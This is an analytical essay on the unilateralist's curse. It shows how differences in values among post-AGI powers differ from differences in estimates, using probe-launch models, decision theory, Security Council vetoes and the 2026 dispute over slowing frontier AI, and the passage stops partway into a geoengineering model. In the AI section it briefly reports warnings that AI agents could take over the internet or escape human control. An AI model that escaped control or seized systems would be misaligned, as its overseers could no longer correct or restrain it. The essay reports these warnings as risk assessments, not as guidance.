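# Disagreement over values and disagreement over estimates among post-AGI powers

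## The unilateralist's curse and its assumption of shared values

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps when any member can act alone and each relies on its own fallible judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with twenty technologically advanced nations, each of which could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone. The most optimistic nation has in effect decided for all twenty, and its estimate is likely to be too high because it is the highest of the twenty.

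"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" defines a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. In its model, all members share the same goal and differ only in what they expect the initiative to bring about. States and companies often have different goals as well, and it is not obvious how much of the theory still applies when they do. Advanced AI makes the problem more serious because it could enable several parties to take irreversible steps.

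### Five powers and the long reflection

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A post-AGI power is a state, company, coalition or AI system that can take irreversible, civilization-wide steps once AGI exists. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, proposed that humanity should settle what it wants before anyone takes such steps. In his strategy, which *What is existential security?* quotes, humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then enters what he calls the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice* describes the long reflection as a period in which humanity works out what its best kind of future would be. Humanity postpones irreversible choices during this period.

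For that to work, everyone able to make such a choice alone has to wait, and the resources in outer space give them a strong reason not to. *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that a country or company that acquired resources there could outgrow and dominate its rivals without military action. It therefore suggests delaying large-scale space settlement to keep options open. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that a humanity-wide agreement to pause and reflect becomes far harder to reach if groups rush to settle space independently.

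Suppose five post-AGI powers have each built self-replicating probes, which can fly to another star, mine what they find and build copies of themselves. A single launch would permanently claim other star systems, and nobody could recall the probes. Each power has to choose between launching now and waiting for the long reflection to end.

### The model

Let V* be the true value of launching now compared with waiting, so V* is negative if launching now would be worse than waiting. Each power's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. A naive power launches whenever its own estimate is above zero.

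Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, a power launches by mistake only when its error is large enough to push the estimate past zero, that is, larger than −V*. It holds back with probability F(−V*). All N powers hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one of them launches is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

Bostrom and colleagues take the errors to be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, which makes the typical error the unit of measurement. If V* = −1, a launch is harmful by about the size of one typical error. A single power then gets it wrong 15.9% of the time. With four powers the chance of a mistaken launch is 49.9% (the paper puts the crossing of 50% here, which is right to the nearest point), and with five it is 57.8%. The same formula gives the chance of at least one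 launch for other cases:

| True value of a launch | 1 power | 4 powers | 5 powers | 20 powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 37% |

Every power in this table is exactly as accurate as the lone power in the first column, and its errors favour neither launching nor waiting. Only the group is biased towards launching, because the highest estimate decides the outcome. As N grows, the probability of a mistaken launch approaches 1, unless the largest possible error is too small to make a negative true value look positive.

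Having more powers does not create the same problem for good steps. If V* = +1, a lone power wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but with five powers, all five would have to make that mistake for the step not to be taken, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas explain this asymmetry in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the working paper behind the published article, and focus on negative values because of it.

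The structure of the unilateralist's curse comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and the winner tends to have overpaid. The unilateralist's curse is also related to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority voting. Bostrom and colleagues describe the theorem as saying that the average estimate of a large group of reasonably competent people tends to be close to the truth. The highest estimate, however, tends to move further above the truth as the group grows, and in a unilateralist situation the highest estimate determines the outcome.

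A similar problem arises when any one member can block a good step. Suppose the five powers negotiate a treaty to hold off all launches during the long reflection, and it takes effect only if all five ratify it. If the treaty is worth +1 and each power judges it with the same noise as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one underrates it enough to refuse. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their examples include vetoes in the UN Security Council, though they attribute some of those to national interest rather than to this problem.

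It is less clear how often the curse does damage in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but observes that societies already have ways of containing the curse. Most cities could probably afford a sulphate programme, but he thinks it very unlikely that one city would start one over the rest of the world's objections, because international negotiation makes the parties share information and estimates. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme disaster, in under-regulated areas and with new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. Interstellar probes plausibly belong in them too.

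### The proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". If a member of a group in a unilateralist situation is acting out of concern for the common good, they should become less likely to act or block alone, until the group as a whole can expect to take neither too many bad steps nor too few good ones. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways to achieve this.

The members can pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five powers average their estimates and act on the average, their errors partly cancel, and at V* = −1 the chance of a mistaken launch drops from 58% to about 1%.

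Powers that cannot talk to each other can still update on being decisive. A power's choice settles whether a probe is launched only if the other four hold back, so each power should judge the value of a launch on the assumption that they have. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid below their own estimates. Each power should therefore launch only if its estimate exceeds some positive threshold. If true values are themselves normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Four powers using the threshold of 1 would launch by mistake about 9% of the time at V* = −1, down from 50%. However, they would also miss more good opportunities. At V* = +1, all four would hold back about 6% of the time, while naive powers would almost never do so.

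If the powers able to take the step decide by majority vote, the result in effect depends on the median estimate, which one wild error cannot move far. At V* = −1, three or more of the five powers would vote for a launch only about 3% of the time. Where no vote is possible, each power can try to predict how a vote would go and act on that prediction.

Members can also defer to existing laws and customs, or create new procedures, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference could agree on guidelines. Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as Bostrom and colleagues' hypothetical norm that only the tallest person able to take the step may decide on it. They do not expect anyone to adopt this norm, but it would remove the group's bias and lower the chance of error to that of a single agent, 16% in the example.

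### Where shared values enter

All of these calculations use a single V*. The published paper assumes that the value of the step depends on its contribution to the common good and is the same whoever takes it. A note to the 2013 working paper says more explicitly that all agents "share a single utility function", which is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Armstrong's (2012) technical addendum to the paper, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, also assumes in its mathematics that, in every possible state of the world, all agents agree on the value of the step being taken and on the value of its not being taken.

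This is a stronger condition than altruism. Another note in the working paper leaves open what the common good consists of. It includes individual wellbeing, but it might also include how wellbeing is distributed, and some things might have value apart from anyone's wellbeing. Two powers could both be sincerely devoted to the common good and disagree about those matters. One might think that filling the galaxy with happy minds is the best thing anyone could do, while the other thinks an untouched galaxy has a value of its own. They would then value the same launch differently even if they agreed on all its physical consequences. Both would be working for the common good without sharing a utility function, though the working paper treats the two as the same thing.

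Self-interest violates the condition more obviously, and Bostrom and colleagues address it in a note. They write that a self-interested agent can reach the wrong decision from the standpoint of the common good either because its interest diverges from the common good or because it overestimates how much the step will serve its interest. A power that launches because it wrongly believes its probes are faster than its rivals' has made an error of estimation, and better evidence might stop it. The curse doesn't explain a launch by a power that correctly expects to own a thousand star systems at everyone else's expense, because the curse is a theory of mistakes and that power has made none by its own standards.

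Each remedy relies on the shared utility function at a particular step, which for pooling is the averaging. Averaging five noisy estimates of one quantity gives a better estimate of it, and powers that share a utility function will all want to do the same thing with the result. If the estimates are of five different quantities, such as what a launch would be worth to each power, their average need not be a good estimate of any of them. Shared aims also give the powers a reason to report honestly, since a false report could only push the group towards a decision that the liar would regret.

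The remedy of updating on being decisive leans on the assumption twice, which is easiest to see in a simplified version of the model. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, replaces the numerical estimates with simple good-or-bad signals that are correct with probability p. Suppose good and bad are equally likely to begin with, and each of the n agents plans to act if its own signal is good. An agent with a good signal reasons that if somebody else acts, its own choice makes no difference, so it need only consider the case in which nobody else does. In that case the other n − 1 agents must all have received bad signals. The probability that the step is good is then

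$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2}}$$

With five powers and signals that are right 75% of the time, this probability is 1 in 28, or just under 4%, so the power should not launch, even though its own signal alone would put the probability at 75%.

But if every power holds back whatever its signal, the others' restraint is no longer evidence about their signals, and a power with a good signal is justified in launching after all. In the stable solution the post derives, agents who receive a good signal act only some of the time, about 15% in a group of fifteen with signals of the same quality. Rational agents avoid near-certain disaster as the group grows, but they still make many mistakes, and a majority vote does much better.

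An agent may ignore the cases in which somebody else acts only if it does not care who acts, and a power that wants the star systems for itself cares whose probes arrive. The others' restraint is also evidence about V* only because they would have launched had their own signals been good, which follows from their wanting the same thing as the power doing the reasoning. If they want different things, a rival may have held back only because it had less to gain.

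Armstrong's addendum shows that common preferences also make enforcement unnecessary. He proves that if identical agents who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can do better by departing from it alone, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on the agents being interchangeable and sharing one payoff. If one agent could improve its own result by changing its strategy slightly, it would improve everybody's, and a small change by all of them in the same direction would also be an improvement, so the original strategy would not have been the best one. The argument does not apply where a change that benefits one power can harm the other four.

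Voting depends on shared values because they affect what a vote means. The jury theorem applies to questions with a correct answer, and it treats each vote as the voter's judgment of what that answer is. A power that loses such a vote learns that most of its peers, who have the same aims, read the evidence differently. It then has grounds to think that the majority's choice will serve its aims better than its own choice would have.

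Deferring to an institution or a single decider is the largest concession, because the others give up the decision altogether, but they lose very little by it if all share a utility function. If the five powers are equally accurate and want the same outcome, any one of them can hand the launch decision to any other and expect an equally good result as if it had decided itself.

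## Telling a difference in values from a difference in estimates

Suppose one of the five powers wants to launch its probes and the other four want to wait. Whether the remedies for the unilateralist's curse can help depends on why that power wants to launch. It may expect better results than the others do, or it may want something they don't. Decision theory separates these reasons by treating a choice under uncertainty as the result of both beliefs and values.

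### The definitions and the test

Let s stand for one of the ways a launch might turn out, p(s) for the probability a power gives it, and u(s) for how much better or worse than waiting the power would find it. The power launches if

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s) > 0$$

which means that the values of all the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, add up to more than zero. A disagreement over estimates is a difference between two powers' p. A disagreement over values is a difference between their u. (Doubling every u changes no choice, so only the proportions matter.)

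In the simplest case there are two outcomes. Either the probes work, which the power counts as a gain of G, or they stop obeying instructions and strip star systems that everyone wanted to keep, which it counts as a loss of L. If q is the probability of failure, the power launches when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which is the same as

$$q < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

The right-hand side is the power's action threshold, the probability of harm above which it prefers restraint, and it depends only on values. A power that finds failure nine times as bad as success is good has a threshold of 10%, and a power that gives them equal weight has a threshold of 50%. If both put the risk at 20%, the first waits and the second launches, although they agree on every fact. Two powers that share a threshold of 10% may also disagree because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, in which case their dispute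 is entirely about the probes.

Most real disputes involve differences in both values and estimates, and the difference in values may stay hidden for a long time. For example, two powers with risk thresholds of 10% and 50% behave alike as long as both estimate the risk at below 10% or both estimate it at above 50%.

The definitions only work if the descriptions of the outcomes are complete. If a power says that a galaxy full of its rival's colonies would be terrible because it expects them to start wars, it is making a forecast, even though the statement sounds like a value. Evidence that the colonies would be peaceful could change its mind. The description of each outcome has to include whether there are wars, along with anything else a power cares about, so that u reflects only what the power wants for its own sake.

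This suggests testing whether both sides would agree on what to do if they had all the same evidence and reasoned about it without error. If they would, their disagreement was over estimates, and if not, it is usually over values. Real briefings only approximate these conditions. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreements about a project often persist after the decision-makers have learned the obviously relevant facts and deliberated together. That is only weak evidence of a difference in values, because some evidence is hard to communicate, such as an experienced engineer's sense that a design will not hold, and people still make mistakes after a thorough briefing.

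Two powers can each be completely certain of their moral views and still oppose each other, without either making the kind of error that drives the curse. One popular explainer of the curse confuses this kind of disagreement with uncertainty. It lists "different moral judgements" and different tolerances for risk among the reasons the parties might be uncertain whether a step is good.

In one of the explainer's examples, four AI developers put the chance that deploying a system would kill everyone at 90%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the most optimistic developer deploys it. Pooling their estimates might prevent that, because the average is about 25%, far above the 1% that one developer already considers too high. In another example, all four agree on 0.1%, but one gives no special weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, and it deploys. Pooling would change nothing here,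 because the average would still be 0.1%. The curse is also a tendency to act more often than is best by a standard the whole group accepts, and the developers in this example share no standard by which deploying is a mistake.

### Hard cases

**Risk.** Two powers agree that a launch has an even chance of securing 1,000 star systems or none, while waiting would secure 400 for certain. A power that values every system equally launches, since it expects 500 on average. A power whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of systems waits, because its expected satisfaction is about 16 from launching (half of √1000) and 20 from waiting (√400). In standard theory, this difference lies in the utility function u. Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, treat attitudes to risk as separate from utility, but on their account too, more evidence would not remove the disagreement, so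 it counts as a difference in values here. A power that calls itself bold may not differ in values, however, since it may just believe that accidents are rarer than others think.

Suppose two powers both value a launch fifty years from now at about 61% of the same launch today. One is impatient and discounts the future by 1% a year. The other cares about all years equally but thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, which gives it about a 61% chance of surviving all fifty. They would bargain over a fifty-year wait in the same way, but good evidence that the coming decades will be peaceful would make only the second power more willing to wait.

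**Priors.** A power's prior is its probability before it takes the evidence into account, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose one power starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that self-replicating probes will escape control, and another starts at 50%. Both then see a test result that is ten times as likely if the probes will escape as if they won't. Correct reasoning takes them to 9% and 91%. They have the same evidence and neither has made an error in using it, so their dispute survives the test, yet it is plainly a dispute about what will happen. (Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors "problematic".)

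We should therefore also ask whether the two powers would still choose differently if they accepted the same probabilities. If their values are the same, they would choose alike whichever probabilities they shared. Asking whether they would agree if they knew how the launch would turn out can miss a difference in values. Powers with thresholds of 10% and 50% would both launch if they knew the probes would work and both wait if they knew the probes would fail, even though their values differ.

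Two powers may want the same systems settled but each insist on doing it themselves, a case that the model of the curse excludes by assumption. This insistence can come from a difference in estimates or in values. If power A opposes B's launch because it thinks B's probes are badly built, an inspection could satisfy A. If A still objects after accepting that B's probes are as safe as its own and that B would govern the settled systems exactly as A would, then A values owning them itself.

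**A power may present self-interest as concern for the common good.** One that wants star systems for itself may say that its launch will spread life through the galaxy. The test applies to its actual aims, so one check is to ask whether it would support an otherwise identical launch if a rival were to own the results. A power's desire for the systems may also have led it to believe sincerely that its launch would be good for everyone. Flawless reasoning would remove that belief but not the desire, so the dispute would probably continue as one over values.

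**Moral disagreement.** If there are moral facts, the power that wants a galaxy full of happy minds and the one that wants it untouched can't both be right. V* in the model of the curse could then be the true moral value of the launch, and each power's moral judgment a noisy estimate of it. The most enthusiastic power would again tend to be the most mistaken.

A power that takes moral uncertainty seriously already reasons somewhat like this. It might give a 60% probability to the view that a launch is worth +10 and 40% to the view that it is worth −20. The expected value is then 6 − 8 = −2, so it waits. A power that gives the same two views 80% and 20% gets 8 − 4 = +4 and launches. Formally, the two powers disagree over estimates, but the calculations are valid only if both moral views can be measured on one scale, and there is no agreed way to construct it.

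The theory of the curse applies to moral disagreement only if two further conditions hold. The powers must want to do what is right, since a power could accept that moral facts exist and ignore them. Their errors must also be at least partly independent, but powers that share a culture may share its moral blind spots. If there are no moral facts, the disagreement is over values, unless reflection would lead the powers to want the same thing, which is a separate question. Whether a moral disagreement is over values or estimates therefore depends on an unsettled issue in philosophy. In practice, it helps to know whether a power treats others' moral judgments as evidence about what it should do, because pooling can still influence a power that does.

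### Why conduct may not show the difference

Since powers can misdescribe their aims, it would be useful to read their beliefs and values off what they do. The difficulty is that p and u affect a choice only through their product. Take any other set of probabilities p′ that rules out the same outcomes as p. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s) = \sum_s p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(s)\right]$$

so a power with beliefs p′ and the values in the square brackets would make exactly the same choices as a power with beliefs p and values u.

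Suppose an observer sees power A launch and power C hold back, and happens to know what A believes and wants. Two accounts of C fit equally well:

| | A (launches) | C, if more pessimistic | C, if more averse to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the probes fail | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Value if they work | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Value if they fail | −9 | −9 | −27 |
| Expected value of launching | +0.9 | −0.75 | −0.9 |

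C may disagree with A only over estimates, because it is more pessimistic, or only over values, because it is more averse to failure. Watching how C responds to new evidence does not show which, because C would change course at exactly the same strength of evidence in either case. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the probes work as if they fail. A pessimistic C lowers its probability of failure from 25% to 10% and launches. A failure-averse C lowers its own from 10% to just under 4% and also launches.

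An observer could try to learn how likely C thinks failure is by offering it a bet that pays a prize only if the probes fail. The odds C demands reveal its estimate only if the prize is worth the same to C whether or not they fail. After a failure there may be little left to buy, so the prize may be worth less. If C puts failure at 25% and the prize would be worth a third as much to it after a failure, C will find the bet exactly as attractive as a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning the same prize. If the observer took 10% as C's estimate, they would wrongly conclude that C agrees with A about the risk.

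Economists say that utility is state-dependent when the worth of an outcome varies with the state of the world. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised the problem in a 1971 letter to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) had shown how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices. In Aumann's example, a man's wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Someone who inferred his probabilities from that choice would wrongly conclude that he thinks her chance is better than even.

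Savage's axioms rule out some cases like this, but the economist Edi Karni, whose *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1985) deals with state-dependent preferences, has argued that they do not solve the problem. The axioms require a person to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but they do not ensure that a given prize is worth the same amount in each. Savage's method yields a single set of probabilities only by assuming, as a convention, that the prize's value stays the same.

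Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 supplementing actual choices with hypothetical ones, made as if the probabilities were known. For C, this would mean finding out what it would do if the chance of failure were exactly 10%. A pessimistic C with an action threshold of 18% would launch, while a failure-averse C with a threshold of 7% would wait. This is again the supplement to the test, and it is weak among rivals because C can only describe what it would do and may have reasons to lie.

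### Vetoes in the Security Council

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union blocked applications for membership in the UN's early years, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. They attribute some vetoes to national interest, but suggest that others may reflect different estimates of what a resolution would contribute to the common good. Their evidence is that governments often defend vetoes in those terms. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would impede peace talks.

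That defence is a forecast, so the test applies to it. The veto came from an estimate if the United States would have let the resolution pass once convinced that it would help the talks. Otherwise it came from some other aim, such as protecting an ally. The veto is consistent with both explanations, and the stated reason is only weak evidence for the first, because a government protecting an ally would also have wanted to give a public-spirited reason. The Soviet vetoes of new members are easier to attribute to interest, since each new member could change how often the Soviet Union lost votes in the General Assembly. But a Soviet diplomat could still have sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the Soviet Union lost fewer votes.

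### The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several AI laboratories called for slower development of frontier AI (the most capable models), and the US and Chinese governments objected for different reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started the dispute on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among democratic countries, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within hours.

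Much of the disagreement within the United States is over estimates. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that President Trump answered that robots taking over the world was "not going to happen", and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, has dismissed the risks as overblown. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Trump called the warnings exaggerated. These are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, and evidence could settle them over time.

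Trump's administration does not dismiss every such risk. Garekar also reports that in June it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks for fear that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. By his own account, Amodei changed his position on slowing AI because the models changed. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

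Some critics think Amodei is still too optimistic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. That doubt is mostly an estimate of how well safeguards work, but whether a risk is "acceptable" also depends on how high it must be to require action, and people who agree on the probability of disaster may disagree about that.

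Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the United States and the world, and he supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Their disagreement is also one over estimates, because they differ on whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. Amodei thinks that coordinated pacing can preserve it, while Trump said that efforts to slow AI could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

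It is less clear why they want the lead. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said Trump expects China to weaponise AI and dominate the world if it gets ahead, which IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) presents as O'Reilly's interpretation. If O'Reilly is right, Trump wants the lead partly because of a forecast. He could also want American primacy for its own sake, and his public remarks fit both explanations.

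The American and Chinese positions show more sign of a difference in values. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called for cooperation and said that fearmongering and confrontation served no one's interest. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a plan to contain China. Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. Each side expects harm from the other's lead, which is partly an estimate that better information could correct. But "ideological security" means keeping a particular political order in place, while Amodei hopes that AI will help spread democracy. These aims would probably still conflict if both sides agreed on all the facts. Appeals to the common good do not help to separate the motives, because both sides make them. Amodei speaks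 of danger to the world, and the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of the "well-being of all humanity", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

The laboratories stated values more explicitly on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, than surrender humanity's control over its own future by building it. This is a value because it ranks one outcome above another. OpenAI also estimates that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that has exactly the aims its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, to be relaxed as confidence in safety grows, that is, as estimates change. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked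 how large a gap in intelligence between AI and people society would accept, a question that could not be settled by safety measurements alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes his post in full.

On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he said he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In effect, he answered the test in advance by saying that a different estimate would reverse the company's decision. Outsiders cannot easily check this promise, but he at least identified the belief on which the decision is supposed to rest.

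Several participants accuse the others of disguised self-interest. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt to secure an early lead through rules that hamper newer rivals. He also argued that the laboratories want to slow down because they could be liable for enormous damages after a serious cyberattack. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic delayed work on a new model by at least six weeks, in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These delays are some evidence against Sacks's reading, but a company worried about liability might accept them too. Opponents of a slowdown also have interests, and neither side's interests show whose forecast is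 right. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that AI companies train on, and Amodei supports bills that would tighten control over where those chips go.

Public opinion is hard to classify for similar reasons. IBTimes UK reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly. Someone might say so because they expect a disaster, or because they dislike the changes they expect even if nothing goes wrong.

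At the end of September, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump committing them to internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that, after a later meeting with the companies, the White House said the companies wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Good audits could narrow the disagreement over how dangerous the models are, but would have little bearing on whether the United States or China ought to lead.

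## Unilateral action when powers want different things

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a launch has one true value, V*, for all five powers. To represent a disagreement over values, give each power i a true value of its own, V_i. This is what a launch would be worth to that power, compared with waiting, if it knew all the facts. The rest of the model stays the same, and the chance that at least one of N powers launches is then

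$$P = 1 - F(-V_1)\,F(-V_2)\cdots F(-V_N)$$

which is the earlier formula if all the V_i are equal.

### Better evidence and the power that gains

Suppose a launch is worth −2 to power A, −1.5 to B, −1 to C, −0.5 to D and +0.5 to E, whoever carries it out. A might want the galaxy left untouched, while E might want it full of happy minds. The five values average −0.9, and the table compares these powers with five others for which a launch has a true value of −0.9. The errors are again normally distributed, and a smaller standard deviation means better evidence.

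| Standard deviation of the errors | Same values: someone launches | Different values: someone launches | A, B, C or D launches | E launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 73% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 84% | 47% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 87% | 18% | 84% |
| 0.25 | under 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 98% |

Among powers with the same values, every launch is a mistake, so better evidence nearly eliminates launches. Among powers with different values, better evidence makes A, B, C and D less likely to launch against their own aims, and E less likely to hold back when a launch would serve its aims. As the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the chance of a launch drops slightly because the four powers that would lose make fewer mistakes. As it falls further, the chance rises again because E becomes surer of its gain.

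At a standard deviation of 0.25, the curse has practically disappeared, with only about a 2% chance that a power launches by mistake. Yet a launch is nearly certain. E has not overestimated anything, and V_E already includes whatever weight E gives to the other powers' losses, so correcting its beliefs will not stop it. Stopping E would require changing what it gets from launching or from waiting, for example by paying it not to launch.

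The number of powers also matters in a new way. Each V_i can be written as the group's average value plus that power's deviation from the average, which makes its estimate

$$\text{average value} + \text{deviation in values} + \text{error}$$

A difference in a power's values affects whether it launches in the same way as an error in its estimate, but evidence reduces only the error. A larger group is therefore more likely to include a power that launches, even if no member makes a mistake. If each power independently has a 10% chance of having aims that a launch would serve, the chance that at least one does is 41% among five powers and 88% among twenty.

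Strategy researchers have found a similar pattern inside firms. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) works out the utility function that would make a single decision-maker choose as a whole organisation does. If any one member can approve a project, the organisation's utility function is close to the highest of its members' utilities for each project. If all must approve, it is close to the lowest. Neither rule gives the average, which earlier research on group choices usually assumed. Someone who treated the five powers as a single "humanity" with a value of −0.9 would likewise predict that it would wait if well informed.

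### Three standards for too much action

In the original model, it doesn't matter whose values are used to judge whether a launch is harmful. If V* is negative, the launch is bad by the launcher's own values, it lowers total value, and every power would oppose it if fully informed. When the powers have different values, a launch can meet some of these conditions and not others.

Judged by the launcher's own values, action is excessive only when a power takes a step it would reject if it knew the facts. A launch by D is excessive in this sense, but a launch by E is not. This standard requires no comparison between powers, and it is the only one of the three under which an excessive launch is the launcher's mistake.

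In the example, the five values add up to −4.5, so any launch, including E's, is excessive when judged by their sum. But adding the values assumes that one unit of value to A is worth the same as one unit to E, and it is not clear what could make that true. E's behavior cannot show whether its gain is +0.5 or +5.5, because E would act the same in both cases if its errors were also eleven times larger in the second. With a gain of +5.5, however, the sum would be +0.5 and a launch would count as an improvement.

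People compare how good or bad things are for different people all the time, though Csaszar and Eklund note that critics such as Peter Hammond and Ken Binmore have called such comparisons of utility intractable. Hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another, and it would be odd if nobody could say whether a launch that destroys A is worse for A than a small delay is for E. Turning these judgments into numbers is harder. Money is one measure, but a rich power will pay more than a poor one for something it wants less. Another method is to score every power's best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0, but that gives a power with little at stake as much weight as one facing extinction. It is also unclear whether to count powers or people, since a state with a billion citizens and a company with a thousand employees might both be able to launch.

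A launch is excessive by the standard of what most powers want, because four of the five oppose it. This standard needs only each power's preference between launching and waiting, so it avoids comparing how strongly they feel, but ignoring that strength is also its main weakness. If a launch were worth +6 to E and the other values stayed the same, the sum would be +1, but four of the five powers would still oppose it.

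Majorities can also contradict themselves when there are more than two options. Suppose three powers are choosing between launching now, launching in fifty years and never launching:

- One ranks them now, later, never.
- Another ranks them later, never, now.
- The last ranks them never, now, later.

Two of the three prefer now to later, two prefer later to never, and two prefer never to now, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is general. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, such as that no single member dictates the result.

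None of this affects the prediction that E will launch. Csaszar and Eklund make a similar point about organisations. They can describe how a group will behave without comparing its members' utilities, because they combine the members' choices and do not look for the best possible rule. Saying that the launch is bad for the group as a whole does require comparing utilities.

### The free-driver problem

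Economists have studied a very similar situation in solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, contrasts it with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Cuts are expensive and benefit everyone, so countries free-ride on each other and do too little. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might cost only about eight billion dollars a year, so a determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem because the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for the whole world.

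Weitzman's free driver may be right about everything and go ahead with geoengineering because it is suffering more from the heat. He imagines rising seas threatening Bangladesh, or high temperatures damaging India's crops. The twentieth nation in Bostrom and colleagues' example goes ahead because it is too optimistic. In practice the two explanations could be hard to separate. Armstrong expects the country that rates the costs lowest and the benefits greatest to start a geoengineering programme, and that country might have misjudged the benefits or might really have the most to gain.

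In Weitzman's model, the citizens of country i all prefer the same level of geoengineering, x_i, and the world gets a level y. Each citizen loses λ for every unit by which y is too high for them and 1 − λ for every unit by which it is too low. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and Weitzman takes it to be above one half because he thinks overdoing geoengineering is probably more dangerous than underdoing it. Geoengineering costs nothing in the model and nobody can undo it. Each country can therefore add more until it is satisfied, and the level ends up at

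$$y = \max(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

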